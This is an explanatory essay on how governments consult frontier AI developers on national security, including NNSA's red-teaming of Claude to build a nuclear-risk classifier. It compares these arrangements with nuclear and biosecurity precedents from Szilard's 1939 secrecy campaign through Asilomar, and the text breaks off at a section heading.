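# National-Security Consultation Between Governments and AI Developers: Precedents and Structure

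## What is a national-security consultation, and why do both sides want one?

A national-security consultation is an exchange of information between a government's security agencies and private experts or companies whose work is relevant to the country's defence. Governments have consulted nuclear physicists, biologists and makers of encryption. In recent years they have begun to consult frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The talks cover what the models can do, what has gone wrong with them, and how hostile states or criminals might use them.

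Some of these exchanges are single meetings or phone calls. A consultation channel is a standing arrangement through which a government security body and private developers exchange information before either acts on it. This definition excludes one-off emergency calls and reports that a company files after the damage is done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described how occasional contact became a standing arrangement. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it wrote that its work with American and British government testers began as "initial consultations" and became an ongoing partnership, with government teams testing its systems at various stages of development.

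In December 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

### The government bodies involved

Five bodies come up repeatedly in the talks with AI developers.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects the US government's most sensitive networks.
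- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps US civilian agencies and infrastructure operators defend their systems.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body within the standards institute NIST, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers, and now appears on NIST's website as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
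- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the semi-autonomous agency in the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government, both to inform governments about the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

The cast changes quickly. The US Treasury had very little to do with AI policy until a few months before June 2026, when a presidential order gave it a leading part, as Horizon, which places technical experts in government, noted in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

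### How consultation differs from regulation, procurement and lobbying

Consultation on its own does not oblige either side to act on what it learns. This distinguishes it from regulation, which sets binding rules backed by penalties. It also differs from procurement, in which the government is a buyer, and from lobbying, in which a company tries to change what the government will decide.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, distinguishes consultation from regulation. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask officials whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers could also give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other chosen partners receive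 it. Under the order, nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

In practice the same companies and agencies meet in all four roles. The Commerce Department contains both CAISI, which runs voluntary tests, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. In June 2026 the bureau sent a private letter restricting foreign access to Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, and the model went offline within days of its launch (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). The Department of Energy also deals with Anthropic in more than one role. Its nuclear agency advises Anthropic on weapons risks, and Anthropic hopes the department's scientists will use Claude across America's research institutions. Anthropic describes the joint nuclear work as an earlier stage of the same partnership.

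AI developers also lobby while they consult with the government. OpenAI, which submits its models for testing, has argued publicly that a civilian agency should evaluate models instead of the NSA. The length of early access was also open to argument. Earlier drafts of the June order set it at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

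Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, combines two of the roles in one office. He heads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. In an interview that month, Clayton called for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, but he also wanted the public to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). His task force is considering mandatory incident reports, so a developer that admits a fault to his staff may be admitting it to its future inspector. Consultation can still be useful, but officials may wonder what a company left out, since it has a reason to be careful about what it tells them.

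### What each side knows

Both sides accept the awkwardness because each has something the other lacks. The developer knows what its model does because it can run the model with the safeguards off, repeat a question a thousand times, and see what customers ask. It also has models that nobody outside has used. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI-testing group Apollo Research, that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that build them, possibly for their whole working lives. Outsiders know very little about this internal use, so a government that examines only released products may be studying outdated models. The June 2026 order partly addresses this problem. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summed up its benefit to the government as an "early look" at powerful systems.

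The government knows more than a developer about who might misuse a model and which facts are dangerous. A developer can see suspicious accounts on its own service, but it has no intelligence service to trace who is behind them. In September 2026, the NSA (2026), with the FBI and CISA, warned that China-based companies were copying American models on an industrial scale by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Agencies can compare reports from several companies with intelligence that no company has.

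Developers also want help that only a state can give. A presidential memorandum that accompanied the June order directs the NSA's AI Security Center to build partnerships with willing companies, and Horizon suggests the work could include vetting staff and hardening data centres. Stix and colleagues proposed an explicit trade: companies would tell government agencies about their internal systems and receive better security and access to energy in return. After the Fable 5 episode, in which a letter from Commerce took a model off the market, companies would presumably also rather hear an agency's worries before launch.

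The gap is widest for nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes the risk hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone". Its staff could not tell which details in an answer would help a bomb-maker, because the people who know are not allowed to tell them. So from April 2024, specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration tried to get dangerous answers out of Claude, a test known as red teaming. After a year they gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two groups.

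NNSA kept its classified information private, and Anthropic did the same with its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore wrote hundreds of artificial test questions based on examples from NNSA and ran them through the classifier. NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels and suggested corrections, and Anthropic repeated the cycle. The exchange produced a working tool but left most of the information gap between them in place, which is perhaps the most that such a channel can be expected to do.

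### An example: a question about a pathogen

A developer is testing a model it plans to release in six weeks. A tester asks how to grow and handle a dangerous pathogen, and the model returns three pages of detailed instructions.

On their own, the developer's engineers can find out how often the model gives this answer, whether the previous model did the same, and whether the safety filter stops it, but not whether the instructions are correct. If the developer hires a biologist, it may learn that most of the text is in any textbook but that one step is not. It still cannot tell whether that step is what has held back a real weapons programme, or whether anyone is now looking for it.

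Government specialists may be able to answer both questions from secret research and intelligence. But they have only three pages of text and cannot see the system that produced them. They do not know how easily a stranger could get the same answer, what a reworded question would produce, or how much useful medical work a block would stop. A block would stop some of this work because a vaccine researcher and a poisoner can type the same words. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the same difficulty with nuclear questions.

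Suppose the two sides now talk. If an official points to the step on the second page, he confirms to everyone in the room that it matters, and that confirmation may be a bigger secret than the step itself. He may prefer to ask the company, without giving a reason, to block a whole class of questions. The company then has to decide whether to weaken its product based on advice it cannot examine. Even a perfectly frank conversation would leave some uncertainty, because neither side knows whether an untrained person could carry out the instructions in a laboratory, and finding out would take an experiment.

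### Classification, clearance and secure facilities

The official also has legal reasons for caution. A government restricts classified information, by law or executive order, to people who hold a clearance and need the information for their work. Most of the American rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009 and the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, oversees. Authorised officials classify information by the harm they could reasonably expect from a leak: Confidential for "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

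A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency head or delegate must have found the person eligible, which is the security clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, which the order defines as needing specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer with a Top Secret clearance is therefore not entitled to a secret merely because it would make her employer's product safer. An official has to decide that she needs it to help the government do its work.

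The order also limits what officials can classify. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. Under that wording, officials cannot classify the three pages about the pathogen while they are on the developer's own computers, although an agency's assessment of them could be Top Secret. The information a developer shares therefore depends on other protections, such as the confidentiality and intellectual-property terms that the June 2026 order provides for. The exception is information on nuclear weapons and materials in the legal category of Restricted Data. The order leaves this to the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it secret from its creation, whoever creates it.

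The rules also cover where classified information is handled. Nobody may take it off official premises without authorisation, and agencies must control the computers that process it. The strictest rooms, for intelligence that reveals sources and methods, are called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Testers therefore cannot type a secret question into an AI company's public chatbot. Someone has to bring the model to a government-approved system, and NNSA did its red teaming of Claude in what Anthropic called a secure environment.

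Two provisions give the system some flexibility. Under the first, officials should, where practicable, prepare material for circulation at the lowest possible level of classification or in unclassified form. NNSA's specialists took this approach with their list of indicators, writing it at a level they could share with Anthropic's team. Under the second, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible in an emergency, to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but must keep the disclosure and the number of recipients small.

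### Five questions about any channel

Channels for physicists, biologists and AI companies look very different on paper. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who convenes the channel? An intelligence agency and a standards institute attract different confidences, which is why OpenAI cared whether the NSA or a civilian body did the evaluating.
2. On what legal basis? It may be a statute, an executive order, a contract or plain goodwill. The basis determines whether either side can walk away.
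3. What is exchanged? A model, a test result, a warning and a list of indicators carry different risks, and a channel that is busy in one direction can be nearly empty in the other.
4. How is it protected? Classification covers the government's secrets, while trade secrets and users' conversations need separate safeguards.
5. Who can check the result? Some channels fall under laws on public meetings and records. In others the participants are the only witnesses.

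For the nuclear classifier, the first four questions are easy to answer. NNSA and Anthropic voluntarily convened the work together. They exchanged model access for expertise, and protected both with a shareable list and artificial data. The fifth question is harder. Axios reported in *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that Anthropic did not publish the findings when the testing was still a pilot, because they were sensitive.

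Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the finished classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful questions, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all questions correctly. If every error was a missed harmful question, nearly three-quarters of the test questions were harmful, whereas Anthropic says nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real use. The absence of false alarms on a few dozen or a few hundred harmless questions is weak evidence of how often they would occur across all customers' conversations. Once in service, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, to recognise them as harmless. Only NNSA, which wrote the indicators, is well placed to judge whether they match what a real weapons programme would ask.

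The encryption disclosures of December 2026 put a much larger public in that position. After consulting technology companies, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director published a joint assessment that encryption was not yet in immediate and widespread danger from the latest progress in AI. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* also quoted Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who confirmed he had been briefed and added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Without those details, a hospital or bank deciding how fast to replace its encryption has to take the assessment on trust.

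## How did governments consult private scientists and companies on nuclear technology?

In 1939, a few nuclear physicists were in much the same position as today's frontier AI developers. Their discovery might lead to a new kind of bomb, governments had not yet taken an interest, and hardly anyone else could judge the danger. The physicists tried to organise secrecy among themselves. Over the following decades, US officials added secrecy laws, permits for companies and consultations with industry.

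### Szilard's campaign to withhold fission research

In December 1938, scientists in Germany found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more neutrons, and these split more nuclei, the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

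On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led a team of nuclear physicists in Paris. He suggested that physicists should perhaps stop publishing on fission, and said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled making a firmer request, that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter only in private. Joliot's team assumed the idea was Szilard's alone. Two days after Szilard wrote, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. Joliot received no cable from Szilard, and in March his team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

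In a telegram at the end of March, Szilard and his friends proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Fermi disliked the idea but had agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues. Two prominent British physicists supported it, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

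Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought that manuscripts sent between four countries would reach Germany anyway. Weart believes the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them.

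The sources disagree about what finally led Joliot to refuse the American request for silence. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, blames a letter in *Physical Review* that was submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart instead blames a press release about neutrons the Washington group had detected, which were in fact a harmless kind. In both accounts, Joliot thought the Americans had already broken the silence they were asking him to keep.

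On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look realistic. A British physicist warned his government, and German scientists wrote to two of their ministries. According to Weart, the paper led to official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

### Breit's committee and how it reviewed papers

Szilard next turned to the US government, which had set up a small committee on uranium after he and Albert Einstein warned it of the danger. He proposed extra pay for young physicists who had to withhold work that would have made their names. The committee did almost nothing. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

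Some physicists had already begun withholding results. Szilard withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi's group held back its measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in producing that element, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

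Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, provided the organisation that had been missing. He raised the issue of censorship at a 1940 meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the meeting to April, and Weart to around the beginning of June. The council appointed a committee on publications, and Breit took charge of its work on uranium.

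1. Journal editors sent Breit any paper on fission before printing it.
2. Breit mailed the paper to other physicists on the committee for comment.
3. The committee released harmless papers for publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers.
4. Breit told authors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

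Within a few weeks, Breit had stopped the publication of sensitive fission research in the United States, although nobody had a legal duty to comply and the government took no part. The war explains much of the physicists' cooperation. German troops were pursuing the defeated French army, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. But Breit's plan was also easier to accept than Szilard's. Breit was a member of the Academy and had the support of one of its committees. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through a single editor, so a few letters were enough to cover most of the field. Authors who agreed to wait would still get credit for their discoveries.

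The secrecy may have mattered a great deal. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks the carbon measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Szilard and George Pegram deserve more credit for withholding it than Breit's committee does. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi thought the idea absurd and lost his temper. Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, finally asked Fermi not to publish it.

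Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that Fermi, Szilard and others had stopped publishing in the journals. He inferred that American nuclear research had become secret and urged Stalin to build a uranium bomb, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). During the war, TIME even reported that the Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

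### Restricted Data and access permits

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, favoured the free circulation of basic science and allowed restrictions only on technical information. Then news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and his committee abandoned the distinction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. Such data was secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army, decided that publication would do no harm.

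The phrase "born classified" came later, but the Commission worked on that principle from the start. As a result, Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, wrote in an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations report, officials had to review hundreds of thousands of wartime documents before releasing them. He added that as late as 1948, the Commission's rules effectively kept unclassified researchers from working on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

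By 1953, companies were pressing for access to reactor technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 left the definition of Restricted Data essentially unchanged but let the Atomic Energy Commission grant access permits. A permit let a company see Restricted Data in specified categories once it had agreed to follow the Commission's security and classification rules and its staff had passed a security investigation. Permits did not cover nuclear weapons, naval reactors or gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium.

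Companies accepted the permit's rules in exchange for the data. At first the Commission did not even ask for the results of their own work. This arrangement kept nearly all Restricted Data within contracts or permits, so the Commission could avoid asking whether the law also covered private inventors who wanted nothing from the Commission. The Attorney General had already recognized this uncertainty in 1947. He thought Congress had meant to cover private work, but suggested amending the act to make this clear. Congress did not act on the suggestion.

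### The centrifuge companies

The question became urgent in 1960, when several American companies wanted to work on gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas to separate out uranium-235, the isotope used in some nuclear weapons. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so excluding American companies would have put them at a commercial disadvantage. But centrifuges might make bomb material cheaply in plants that were easy to hide. *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (National Security Archive, 2012) includes the Commission's warning that building a secret plant would "not be too difficult".

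In 1961 the Commission extended its permit rules to centrifuges and added new terms. Companies had to make their technical data available to the Commission and license their inventions for government use, in return for royalties. These terms applied even to a company that had its own design and did not want to see any government secrets.

By 1964 the Commission's contractors were well ahead of private industry in centrifuge technology, and its staff proposed ending companies' access to the government's centrifuge data. A new regulation, Part 26, would control what the staff came to call "Private Restricted Data". Before publishing it, the Commission sent the draft privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the major electric utilities and equipment manufacturers. Forum officials worried that companies would have to hand over trade secrets, which the Commission had not always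 kept from their competitors. The staff addressed each of their criticisms, and one Forum member reported that the participants were "very much pleased".

The private talks had dealt with practical objections but not constitutional ones. As a trade body, the Forum was a good guide to what its members would accept, but it had less reason to ask whether the government was entitled to make the rule. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had given the Commission such sweeping power. When the draft became public in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called its statutory basis "fragile" and found that it violated the right to free speech. The American Civil Liberties Union also objected, and the Forum itself later advised the Commission to ask Congress for clearer authority. In January 1969, after five years of drafting, the commissioners set the regulation aside and never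 issued it.

Keeping gas centrifuge technology secret also depended on other countries. According to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, the United States reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands in 1960 on classifying the technology. A. Q. Khan still stole it, and it then spread to Iran and North Korea.

### KMS Fusion and the private contract

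Late in 1969, a Michigan research group called KMS Industries consulted the Commission about its own work on fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The company hoped to start the reaction by heating small fuel pellets with laser pulses. The method might generate electricity, but it could also help in designing thermonuclear weapons. Once again, a private company was producing information that the Commission regarded as secret from the moment it was created.

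Without Part 26, the Commission fell back on contracts that involved no payment but gave it a legal basis for controlling the data. Its own lawyers had argued against this method two years earlier, writing that "control by a process of negotiation seems an inappropriate method of governing," partly because companies in the same position might get different terms. The contracts did have one practical advantage, which was that a company that had signed one could not easily claim that nobody had authority to restrict it.

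Keith Brueckner, a former nuclear weapons physicist whose company was KMS Fusion, also struggled to patent his work. He applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970. The Patent Office placed the application under a secrecy order that October and lifted the order four years later. It then rejected his claims because it considered the invention useful only in an atomic weapon. A court reversed that decision in June 1980 because the pellets also had civilian uses. The Energy Department, the eventual successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, sided with Brueckner.

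Private work sometimes led the government to relax its secrecy. Alex Wellerstein, who wrote *Restricted Data*, a history of nuclear secrecy, told Inverse that Brueckner's patent filings led the government to declassify its own earliest laser-fusion research. KMS Fusion eventually failed after achieving much less than Brueckner had promised.

It is hard to say how often officials classified private work. The Federation of American Scientists once described a case as the only one, then corrected itself. Two former heads of the Energy Department's classification office remembered others, and one thought these included some of KMS Fusion's technology. In its review of Wellerstein's book, the Federation dated the most recent case to 2001 and called the policy constitutionally questionable.

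### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 the US government tested its power over private citizens by asking a court for an injunction to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland. Lawyers call blocking publication in advance "prior restraint". The article was titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland had worked from published material and from questions he asked government scientists, and the government did not claim that he had seen classified documents.

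Government lawyers accepted that some of the information was already public but argued that it could become secret again when a writer "drew together" the scattered parts. The magazine replied that the law was unconstitutionally broad and vague because it restricted everything on a subject and gave ordinary citizens no fair notice of what had been declassified. On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction. He identified concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources.

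The injunction lasted less than six months. Chuck Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, set out similar ideas in a letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government then dropped its case, so no higher court decided whether the law could apply to information that private citizens had worked out themselves. A year later the Justice Department said it would not prosecute anyone.

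By suing, the government had also confirmed the information it wanted to keep secret. To show that the article was dangerous, the Secretary of Defense swore that it correctly described the basic principles of a thermonuclear weapon. The House committee asked whether his statement was a wrongful disclosure. An official who objects to one step in a model's answer about a pathogen faces the same difficulty, because the objection can confirm that the step is correct.

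Energy Department officials still told Congress that the law had worked. Representative Paul McCloskey suggested that they relied more on the threat of the law than on the law itself, and the department's deputy general counsel answered that this "may very well be true". Such uncertainty can encourage people to consult officials before they publish, but it can also silence people who have done nothing illegal. McCloskey noted that the department had classified a letter in which four government scientists complained to a senator about misuse of classification. The department declassified the letter one day before a public hearing on the subject.

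### The threat that power plants must defeat

By 2001 the nuclear industry's main security concern was physical attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power plants, sets a "design basis threat", which specifies the number of attackers, weapons, explosives and tactics that a plant's private guards must be able to defend against. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC decided to make this requirement more demanding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

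The NRC's threat analysts began by studying intelligence on terrorist attacks around the world to learn who had used a weapon, where, how often and against what kind of target. In January 2003 they sent a draft to power companies, federal agencies and state governments, and met with them to discuss it. The NRC asked industry what private guards could reasonably defend against and what it would cost. The five-member commission approved the final version by majority vote in April.

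The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's representative, objected to several parts of the draft.

- **Vehicle bomb.** The institute thought a bomb of the proposed size improbable and said that some sites lacked the land to keep one far enough away. The analysts reduced it to the size the institute had proposed.
- **Weapons.** The institute put the cost of defending against one weapon at $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. The analysts removed several weapons but kept one that terrorists had used extensively since the 1970s. The commissioners removed it.
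- **Violent insider.** The institute estimated that defending against an employee who joined the attack would cost up to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for staff. The analysts kept this threat, but the commissioners stated that plants could reduce its likelihood through background checks, drug testing and other vetting.

The institute also relied on a regulation from 1967 that excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC had written it with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida reactor in mind. The industry argued that the larger bomb and some of the weapons were those of such an enemy, so defending against them was the government's responsibility.

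GAO called the process generally logical and well defined, but concluded that the consultation had created an opportunity for industry to influence the threat assessment, and the appearance that it had, because the same analysts were judging the intelligence and hearing the objections. NRC officials answered that they had changed their minds because of further analysis, not industry pressure, and had done both tasks at once to save time. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further, telling a House subcommittee that the report detailed "inappropriate influence".

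GAO's narrower wording fits the evidence better. The change to the vehicle bomb matched the industry's figure, which looks suspicious, but the analysts also resisted two of the industry's demands. The Energy Department, using similar intelligence on the number of attackers, included weapons for its own comparable sites that the NRC left out, though this does not show who was right. Once analysts have discussed the cost of defending against a threat with the people who must pay for it, outsiders can't tell whether the analysts lowered their estimate because of the evidence or the expense.

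GAO recommended that a different office collect industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what private guards can reasonably be expected to face. NRC officials said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, but they planned to separate intelligence analysis from consultation. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress had already directed the NRC to consider 12 factors when it next revised its definition of the threat, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The revision was to go through a public rulemaking.

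Outsiders could check this consultation unusually well. The details of the threat were not public, but GAO's auditors read the commissioners' votes, interviewed three of the four commissioners who had served at the time, and wrote both a classified and a public report. They also watched mock attacks on plants, and during one inspection they saw a lapse that might have let the guards learn in advance what the attackers would do.

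### Confidential inspections by the industry

Companies also exchange sensitive safety information among themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its leaders later told the NRC that many in the industry had realized within weeks of the accident that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety.

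Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams to inspect plants and collects data on equipment, power output and unusual events, which managers can use to compare their reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. Jeff Place of INPO explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that staff write up an "area for improvement" when an inspection or the monitoring data shows large enough gaps. The members oversee INPO but have given it the authority to press any one of them to change. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* links this unusual arrangement to the industry's recognition that the actions of any one utility affect all the others.

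INPO does not publish its inspection reports. The argument is that plant managers will be more open with experienced colleagues if the findings will not appear in a newspaper or a licensing dispute. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told E&E News in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The outlet also noted that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO began, but the NRC regulated the same plants throughout, so the safety record cannot show how much confidentiality contributed.

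The objection is that the public cannot find out which faults INPO found or whether the plant repaired them. GAO (1991) reviewed INPO's relationship with the NRC for two members of Congress, who thought INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's work if the NRC used them properly. The advocacy group Nukewatch reads GAO's review as evidence that INPO's reports have already reduced the safety information available to the public. It adds that the NRC does not routinely use the reports in oversight and licensing. If Nukewatch is right, a plant may be frank with INPO while the NRC and the plant's neighbours learn little from what it discloses. The arrangement is tolerable mainly because the NRC can carry out its own inspections of the plant.

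### What made these channels work, and what AI shares

People joined these channels for different reasons, and the reasons largely determined how long the channels lasted.

| Channel | Convener and legal basis | What passed, and how they protected it | Who could check | Why people took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breit's committee | National Research Council; no legal basis | Unpublished papers, sent to a few physicists | The physicists themselves | War, and credit for their discoveries |
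| Access permits | Atomic Energy Commission; 1954 act | Government secrets, under security rules | The Commission | They needed the data |
| Plant-threat revision | NRC; its power to license plants | A draft threat and comments on cost, mostly withheld from the public | GAO, in a classified report | They had to meet the final rule |
| INPO | Utilities; membership | Plant data and confidential findings | INPO and its members | One accident could harm them all |

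All four channels involved few participants. Only a few laboratories could do the important fission experiments in 1939, and INPO had 27 members when the NRC described it. A small number of companies also do the most advanced AI work, so officials can still reach most of it by contacting them. But Joliot's refusal was enough to end Szilard's plan, and a frontier developer in another country could also end an agreement among American companies by refusing to join.

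Nuclear weapons also need scarce material. Someone who had read Morland's article still had no plutonium or enriched uranium, so secrecy was only one of several barriers. The nearest equivalent in AI is the large stock of specialised chips needed to train a leading model. The need for chips limits who can build one, but a thief can copy a finished model because it is a computer file. Distillation can also reproduce some of its abilities without theft.

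AI differs from nuclear technology most in who owns the secrets. In the 1950s the US government controlled the fissionable material and most of the knowledge, so it could offer companies access in return for obedience. A frontier AI developer already owns its model. The government can still offer expertise on nuclear weapons, as it did when its specialists helped Anthropic build a classifier. For most other AI capabilities, its position is closer to the one it had with the centrifuge companies and KMS, when the companies had the invention and the legal basis for controlling it was weakest. Whether a law could make AI findings secret from the moment they are created is a separate question.

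INPO may be hard for AI developers to copy, although they too have reason to fear that one company's accident would bring restrictions on them all. American utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories, so they lost little by showing each other their faults, while AI developers compete for the same customers. INPO's members also knew that the NRC could inspect their plants and take action against them. The voluntary framework in the June 2026 order gives US officials no comparable licensing power over new AI models.

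## How did governments consult biologists and DNA suppliers on biosecurity?

The US officials who consulted nuclear companies were dealing with a small industry and a scarce material. Biologists work in thousands of university, hospital and company laboratories, using published methods and organisms that reproduce on their own. Biology also has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Laws limit who may hold certain dangerous pathogens, but for most other purposes US officials have relied on conditions attached to federal grants, which scientists and companies without federal funding can usually ignore.

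### Asilomar and the committee on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried about what they might create by accident, such as a gut bacterium carrying genes from a virus that causes cancer in animals.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and several colleagues published a letter in three leading journals asking scientists to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues also called for a meeting to discuss the hazards.

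About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Three working groups had already assessed the risks of plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from more complex organisms. The participants refined and partly lifted the ban, according to *Trust in Science*. They agreed that riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and that a few experiments should be postponed.

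Berg's request was easier to accept than Szilard's 1939 plea for secrecy because Berg and his colleagues publicly asked everyone to postpone the same experiments. A laboratory that went ahead could hardly have published its results without embarrassment.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which met as soon as the conference ended. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 based on the scientists' recommendations. Universities that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, while companies did so voluntarily. The committee generally met in public and later added members from outside science.

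The scientists at Asilomar concentrated on accidents and left out deliberate misuse. This may have made agreement easier, since discussing weapons would have brought in military officials and their secrets. The guest list also mattered. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg appears to have chosen most of the delegates himself, and they did not include Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and expert on biological warfare. Meselson's friendship with Henry Kissinger had played a significant part in President Richard Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American biological weapons programme.

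The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the conference, while states organised the treaty. Neither gave biologists and security officials a regular way to talk to each other. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly built a large weapons programme, whose scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Berg's letter had asked scientists to stop similar experiments because they might cause an accident.

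### The Fink report and the NSABB

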